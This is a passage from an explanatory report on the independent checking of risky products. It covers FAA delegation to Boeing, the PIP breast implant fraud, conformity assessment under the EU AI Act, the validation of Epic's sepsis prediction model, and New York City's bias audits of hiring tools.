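Congress addressed several of these failures in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, and must report later changes that affect this information. The FAA must check at several stages whether a system has changed enough to count as new. It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also approves each authorised representative individually, and managers who interfere with the representatives' work face penalties.

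The representatives still work for the manufacturer, so the law relies more on disclosure and protection than on independence. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general said it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's authorised unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

Boeing also had authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. Every finished plane needs one to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. According to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, citing production problems, for the 787 in 2022.

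In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The plane was about two months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had been responsible for its certificate. A government inspector at the end of the production line can't easily see that bolts are missing behind a finished cabin wall. The accident is therefore evidence of bad work in Boeing's factory, but not of the effects of Boeing issuing its own certificates.

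The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 a month. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks. In July 2026 it restored Boeing's full authority to issue them for both the MAX and the 787. This followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. By then the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 a month.

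The FAA justified its decision by saying that Boeing and government inspectors had been reaching similar findings, Funk reports. Comparing their findings was sensible and better than trusting Boeing's assurances, but it was a weaker test than the back-checks in Gujarat. Boeing and the FAA inspected different aircraft, so the comparison could show whether one was more lenient than the other but not what both had missed. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was watching for differences. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, when someone might have noticed the missing bolts.

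Similar findings on finished aircraft are weak evidence of whether Boeing's representatives would now report a doubt about a new design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a perfect inspection of the two aircraft that crashed would have confirmed that it was installed as intended. The FAA approved the design of the MAX 10, the largest version of the jet, in October 2026 after years of delay. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, these include an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

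## Notified bodies, the PIP breast implants and the EU AI Act

The FAA has to approve a new airliner, no matter how much of the work Boeing's staff do. Most products sold in the European Union need no government approval before sale. The manufacturer declares that its product meets the law and puts a CE mark on it. For riskier products, it usually first needs a certificate from a notified body, typically a private firm that an EU state has designated to check products of that kind.

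The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies this system to AI. The Act doesn't require an outside assessor for every "high-risk" AI system, though news reports often say it does. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will do its own assessment. Whether people lose much protection that way depends partly on how good notified bodies are. In the best-known case, a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body certified its quality controls.

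### How a manufacturer chooses its checker

Conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. EU legislators choose from a common set of eight basic procedures, lettered A to H (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). In procedure A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment. In B, a notified body examines the product's design. In H, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which is the set of written procedures by which a company designs, makes and tests its products. Legislators are supposed to pick the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards.

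The manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU that is designated for its type of product, and pays it under a contract. The state decides which bodies may compete for this work and can withdraw a designation. A public accreditation body in each country normally checks that notified bodies are competent and impartial. National authorities also test some products already on sale, but they do not routinely repeat a notified body's recent assessment, so Europe has no equivalent of the disparity rate for American hospital accreditors.

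For some products, a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards in full may do its own assessment instead of using a notified body. European standards organisations write these detailed technical standards at the European Commission's request, and a product built to them is presumed to comply with the law.

### Industrial silicone at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants near Toulon in southern France. In 1997 it chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, according to *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), a note by the London barristers' group Brick Court Chambers.

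PIP had declared that it used a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, but it filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that his staff used the notice to hide the containers of unapproved gel and the related paperwork. During those years TÜV did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants.

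The US Food and Drug Administration inspected the same factory in 2000, because PIP was selling saline-filled implants in America, and then sent PIP a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. TÜV was certifying the factory's quality system at the time. The American inspectors were looking at a different product, and they did not discover the silicone fraud either.

The fraud came to light after French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medical products agency went to the factory and found that most of the implants made since 2001 contained a different gel from the one declared. The agency stopped their sale. About 300,000 women had received PIP implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). A British expert review in 2012 found that the implants were far more likely to rupture than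 other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Some of the government's delegates at Boeing knew of the danger and did not report it, whereas TÜV did not find the fault in the first place. A quality system consists largely of documents that the manufacturer writes, so auditing it on an agreed date works reasonably well for catching carelessness but poorly for catching dishonesty. It isn't clear that TÜV's fees contributed to this failure. But manufacturers would have found a notified body less attractive than its competitors if it arrived without warning and asked to see invoices, and the law at the time did not clearly require either practice.

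### What a certifier owes to patients

PIP went bankrupt, so women who wanted compensation sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 and argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown TÜV that the company was not using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

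In February 2017 the European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. This rule is weak because a notified body that makes few checks will rarely find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further.

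The court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether a careless body must pay patients damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). DW therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that TÜV was not responsible.

National courts reached conflicting decisions, sometimes within the same country. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in 2020, in another PIP case, it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021, the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent, but only for the last few years of the fraud.

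The prospect of damages ought to make certifiers careful, and unlike concern for reputation, it comes with a court that can force disclosure of what the certifier did. But the Paris judgment came 11 years after the fraud was exposed. A manager deciding how thoroughly to audit a client next month may give little weight to a lawsuit that far off.

### Unannounced audits and fewer notified bodies

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit device manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. They were to test recent products and compare how much raw material a company had bought with how many goods it had made. That comparison could have exposed PIP's use of unapproved silicone. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory, but only once every five years.

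The EU also became stricter about who could be a notified body. From 2013, experts from other countries and the Commission joined national authorities in assessing these bodies. Under the 2017 regulation, every notified body had to apply for designation again. About 80 had covered medical devices at the time of the scandal, but only about 20 had qualified by May 2021, when the regulation began to apply. The number later rose to around 50.

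Manufacturers then had to queue for certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, because hospitals might have run short of devices still without new certificates.

The drawbacks of the reforms are easier to see than the benefits. The fall in the number of notified bodies shows that admission became harder, and the firms that dropped out were probably weaker than those that stayed. But without repeat inspections, nobody can tell how often the remaining firms miss a serious fault. An unannounced audit every five years is a fairly weak deterrent for a company that cheats every day, although it is much better than eight audits arranged in advance.

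### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider is responsible for meeting them. This is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment.

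The table shows who assesses each kind of system. It combines the rules in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*, the Act's main provision on the subject, with the changes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics: infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections | The provider alone |
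| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the EU's "common specifications" | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body that the provider chooses. A public authority takes its place if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

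The pharmacy chain's chatbot would probably fall in the last row, because EU law treats most software that helps decide a particular patient's treatment as a medical device. A notified body would then have to examine it. If the chain also used AI to choose which pharmacists to interview, the company that made that tool would assess it without a notified body, even if the tool wrongly rejected many applicants.

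Even for biometrics, the outside check may be temporary. The Commission asked for harmonised standards in May 2023, but the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management, so it does not let providers skip the notified body for the Act's technical requirements. Once the remaining standards are published, a company selling face-recognition software to shops will be able to follow them and certify itself.

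The provider of an Annex III system can also decide that it is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasoning, which authorities may ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. Boeing described MCAS as a change to an older system, which shows what can go wrong when the maker does the classifying. Under the AI Act, officials who doubt a classification at least have a public entry to follow up.

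### What goes into the file

Every provider must prepare technical documentation and set up a quality management system. The documentation describes the system's purpose and design, the data used to train it, the tests and their results, and the arrangements for human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

The Act calls assessment by the provider "internal control". The provider checks that its quality system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, according to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. No outsider has to read any of this before the product goes on sale. Authorities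 can demand the documentation afterwards, and providers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires a provider that uses a notified body to submit the same documentation and a description of its quality system. The provider must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which stops it from trying several at once. The notified body can have full access to the training and test data if needed. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model, including the internal numbers that determine the model's behaviour, only after all other reasonable means have failed.

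That is much better access than most outside evaluators of AI get. The notified body issues a certificate if the system passes, and otherwise must refuse and give detailed reasons. The provider must tell the notified body about any later change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again.

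Annex VII does not mention unannounced audits. This matters less for AI in medical devices, because medical device law already requires them, but a biometrics company could in principle be told of every visit in advance, as PIP was. The Act is stricter on conflicts of interest than the American rule for hospital accreditors, since it bars notified bodies from any consulting work that might compromise their independence. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance and can be fined, but the Act does not settle whether a person harmed by a badly checked system can sue the body that checked it.

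The 2026 amendments introduced a more independent arrangement for a few systems. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission delegates the work to a notified body. The provider pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can end the delegation at once if the work is inadequate. This separates payment from selection, as in Gujarat, though without random assignment or back-checks. The arrangement will rarely apply, because biometric systems are the only ones in this group that can need a notified body.

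### Why legislators relied on internal control

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for limiting outside assessment of the systems in Annex III, at least at first: professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, and these systems pose different kinds of risk. A firm that knows how to test a lift, for example, may not know how to tell whether an exam-marking system is unfair to some pupils. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it also argued that AI was changing fast and that expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop.

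The queues for medical device certificates support this argument. Demanding certificates from notified bodies that did not exist would have kept good products off the market or encouraged hasty approvals. But the argument depends on limited capacity, so it should weaken as capacity grows. Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the rest of Annex III without a new law. In deciding, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

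The Commission will struggle to judge how well internal control works, because the Act does not require anyone to reassess a random sample of self-assessed systems. Complaints and reported accidents will reveal some failures, but they are less likely to reveal a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, since each rejected applicant sees only their own result.

Jacobs and colleagues object that internal control is a one-off exercise. A notified body comes back to audit the provider's quality system, but nobody has to do this for a provider that assessed itself, even though an AI system's performance can deteriorate with use. They also criticise the Act for borrowing risk categories from older product laws. Most custom-made medical devices, for instance, do not need an outside assessment whatever their risk, so AI inside them escapes the high-risk rules completely. (All four work for Germany's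 accreditation body, which approves certifiers, so it is not surprising that they favour more certification. The gap for custom-made devices is real all the same.)

The final amendments have since resolved one of their complaints. The Commission's draft would have let some assessors of AI in products examine only the company's quality system, but the final text requires them to examine the AI as well. It also clarifies that a manufacturer need not hire a notified body merely because its product contains AI, if the product law lets it rely on harmonised standards instead and those standards also cover the AI Act's technical requirements.

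Other critics think the high-risk rules are already too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". That description fits internal control at least, because the amendments postponed the provider's duties and left most of them intact. It is hard to judge whether those duties are excessive before any provider has had to carry them out.

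### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union justified the delay by citing late standards and member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

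It is uncertain how many notified bodies will be ready. The rules for designating them have applied since August 2025, but some member states were late in appointing the authorities responsible, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. As a stopgap, notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if their existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

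The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without anyone, including its maker, having assessed it under the Act.

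## A sepsis prediction tool and the checking of clinical AI

American hospitals relied for years on an AI tool that only its maker and its customers had assessed. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of the country's hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, and prompt treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. They found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported.

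Epic has since released a better version, and outside researchers have roughly confirmed the company's claims about it. Epic's self-assessment therefore served hospitals fairly well this time, after misleading them about the earlier version.

### What Epic and Michigan measured

The original model was a fairly simple formula that turned information in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Each hospital chose the score at which staff would get an alert.

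Epic's documents listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5.

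Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reviewed the records of 27,697 adults at Michigan's university hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

The AUC summarises performance at every possible alert threshold, but a nurse works with only one. Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, so it caught 843. Three more measures follow from these counts:

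sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged) = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

positive predictive value (share of flagged patients who had sepsis) = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

patients flagged per true case = 6,971 ÷ 843 = 8.3

For every 1,000 patients admitted, the results would look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

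A hospital that picked 181 patients at random would find about 12 of the 66 sepsis cases. The model found 22, which was better than chance but not by much. Of the patients without an alert, 95 per cent did not have sepsis, compared with 93 per cent of all patients, so staff could learn very little from the absence of an alert.

Many of the 22 patients were already getting treatment. At Michigan, only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, about five in every 1,000 admissions. Staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

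### Why the two tests disagreed

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed as sepsis cases, although billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. It dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used federal surveillance criteria together with diagnosis codes, which it counted only when patients also had signs of inflammation and organ damage.

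Other researchers could reproduce Epic's result by using a similar definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a hospital study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, the top of Epic's range.

The timing of the predictions mattered even more. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this raised the model's measured accuracy. They calculated accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, each time discarding more of the late scores.

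| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows use the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis. A developer could truthfully report 0.87 for a tool that did no better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis.

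The criterion in the last row is strict because it treats a single lactate blood test as a sign that the doctor has recognised sepsis. The doctor may only be considering sepsis at that point, and an alert could still be useful. The criterion also leaves the model with less data. When Kamran and colleagues discarded only the scores that came after orders for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor.

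Patients also differ from one hospital to the next. A 2023 study of nine hospitals found that the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan's hospital treats many complicated cases, so its result was probably worse than a typical hospital would have seen. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations.

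### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before turning the model on. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, while doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

This is a fair point about the false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67 per cent of sepsis cases it already missed. And the configuration was a real one, chosen by the hospital's own operations committee.

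Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had presented the same 183 patients as a sign of how little the model added. Which reading is right depends on how much of a burden 38 checks are for a busy ward and on whether staff keep responding to alerts that are usually wrong, and accuracy figures measure neither. Later that summer, a more favourable independent study came out of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed it in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*. The randomised trial tested whether warnings in the emergency department led to faster antibiotics, which is closer to what patients care about than accuracy is, so even a mediocre predictor may help if it prompts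 staff to act sooner.

Epic denied being secretive, because its customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures on a company website. But hospitals still deciding whether to buy the software couldn't see them, nor could researchers who didn't work for a customer. The Michigan researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". If Epic had published its definition of sepsis alongside its AUC, other specialists could have spotted the problem without access to patient records.

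### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic also let each hospital retrain the model on data from its own past patients.

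Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The original version's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

The researchers compared the four systems at thresholds where each caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 patients.

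| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Sepsis cases | Cases flagged | All patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | 25 | about 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | 38 | about 150 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | 21 | about 80 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | 11 | about 50 |

Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch as large a share of its sepsis cases as Emory caught at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could set it far too high or too low. This is the best argument for local validation, which means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. A hospital cannot work out the right threshold from the developer's average results, even if they are good and honestly reported.

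The 60 per cent figure also somewhat overstates the tool's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases. With those patients included, the model gave a usable warning for about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases.

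False alarms remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, many of them repeats for the same patient, to catch one case of sepsis that would develop within 12 hours.

In 2024 Dutta and colleagues tested the new version as a careful buyer would, running it for almost six months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States, without showing its scores to clinicians. Hiding the scores kept the alerts from changing the treatment that the researchers were using to identify sepsis, a problem that Wong, Currey and colleagues could not rule out. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had trained the model on, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions.

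The new version also relied less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores that came after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores that came after the first lactate test.

Nobody has shown that the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests either version saves lives. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. But staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient does better.

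Retraining on local data probably explains much of why Epic's figures held up the second time, since a model fitted to a hospital's own patients should do well there. Epic had also switched to a public definition that anyone could apply, and it knew by then that outsiders would check. The evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Epic had not become much more open, however. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to cite a February 2025 video call with two people at Epic as their source for the company's accuracy figures.

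### What hospitals do with the evidence

The Michigan researchers come close to being independent evaluators, since Epic had no power over them. They worked for a hospital that was using the model, but a customer has good reason to find out whether a product works. They also had the patient records, which an outside evaluator would have struggled to get.

A hospital that finds a fault has no duty to tell anyone. It can raise the threshold or switch the tool off, and other hospitals will not learn of the fault. The Michigan findings became public because academics wanted to publish them.

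Publication also does not force anyone to act. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper. Another 95, with 731 hospitals in total, had moved to the new model. Some of those still using the original may have tested it and found that it worked for them, but it did worse than the new model at every site where Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two.

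Many hospitals do not test their tools. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey and reported in *Health Affairs* that about two-thirds of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent said they had checked models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent said they had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have done so. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean a six-month silent trial or a few hours' work on a spreadsheet, so the share that tests its tools well is probably lower.

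Once a hospital has set up an accuracy test, it can check for bias without much difficulty, mostly by repeating the test for separate groups of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they expected from how common sepsis was in each group. But a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases in some groups to learn anything, and may have no staff who can run the test.

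### Which tools the drug regulator checks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information about patients or medicine in general, and it must support or advise health professionals. Finally, those professionals must be able to review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

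The January 2026 guidance loosened the rules for some software that offers a doctor a single recommendation. But software that predicts a time-critical event stays under FDA oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists sepsis alerts among the products the guidance treats as devices.

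Some companies have taken sepsis products through FDA review. Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* explains that the agency authorised a test from Prenosis and attached requirements that apply after it goes on sale. FDA records show that the agency cleared a sepsis warning device from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026. This kind of clearance means the agency considers a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker normally supplies the evidence, so the FDA is reviewing a self-assessment, though it can ask for more evidence.

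Neither of the 2026 validations of Epic's model mentions an FDA clearance for it. The guidance isn't binding, and classifying sepsis alerts as devices protects patients only as far as the agency enforces that classification against tools already in hospitals. Clearance would not replace local validation, given how much the model's performance varied among four health systems.

### Certificates for hospitals that use AI

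Private accreditors have stepped in. In June 2025 the Joint Commission formed a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would bring AI guidance to more than 80 per cent of American health care organisations. The commission's hospital inspectors had previously missed many of the serious deficiencies that state teams found.

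The first guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, issued on 17 September 2025, recommended that hospitals adopt AI policies, validate tools locally and monitor them in use, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). It also covered privacy, safety incident reporting, and checks for risk and bias. The guidance is not binding, as the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Hospitals may interpret the advice on local validation flexibly and fit it into their existing procedures, HIT Consultant (2025) reported. This flexibility helps small hospitals that lack statisticians, but it also allows a hospital to follow the guidance without measuring how often its sepsis alerts are right.

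In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. The following month Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The Joint Commission had reviewed how the health system managed AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training.

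The certification assesses whether a hospital has sound procedures for governing its AI products. It does not evaluate the individual products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out. A hospital with a committee, a policy and a monitoring plan could therefore have earned it while running the original sepsis model. Good procedures should lead a hospital to discover that a tool works badly, but audits of procedures did not expose the bad implants at PIP. The certificate would be better evidence that a hospital's tools work if surveyors asked for local validation results and repeated part of the validation themselves.

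Competitors are offering similar products. The accreditor URAC gave its first health AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). In December the American College of Radiology launched a programme that will examine how radiology departments govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). These programmes are too new for anyone to know whether certified organisations use safer tools.

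The Coalition for Health AI had earlier promoted a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test the AI products themselves on patient data. Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that the coalition's members included Microsoft, Google and large hospital systems with AI businesses. They argued that such members might shape the tests to suit their own products or make entry expensive for smaller rivals.

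That objection is strong against a laboratory that passes or fails competing products, but weaker against the coalition's advice on hospital governance, where members have less to gain from biasing the rules. The coalition's defenders could answer that big hospitals and technology companies have most of the data and expertise that testing requires. Shared laboratories could have helped small hospitals most, by identifying poor products before they bought them, though each hospital would still have had to find its own alert threshold.

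## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires outside testing of some hiring software, whereas academics tested Epic's sepsis model because they took an interest in it. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use certain tools only if an "independent auditor" has checked them for racial and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

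Few employers have posted an audit. Even an audit that follows every rule can measure too little to reveal discrimination, and others can contain invented data or bad arithmetic. These problems need different remedies. Stricter enforcement might produce more audits, but it cannot improve one that already meets the law's requirements.

### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or make recommendations about job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. Software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

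Suppose the pharmacy chain uses software to score job applicants. The law applies if the score counts for 40 per cent of the decision and the CV and interview for 30 per cent each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the software and the applicants are the same.

An employer that uses a covered tool must post a summary of the latest audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice explains how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

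Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. The paper puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day.

### The impact ratio

The central measure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

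In the department's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. White applicants have the highest selection rate of any racial or ethnic group, so the calculation is:

white applicants: 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%

Black applicants: 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%

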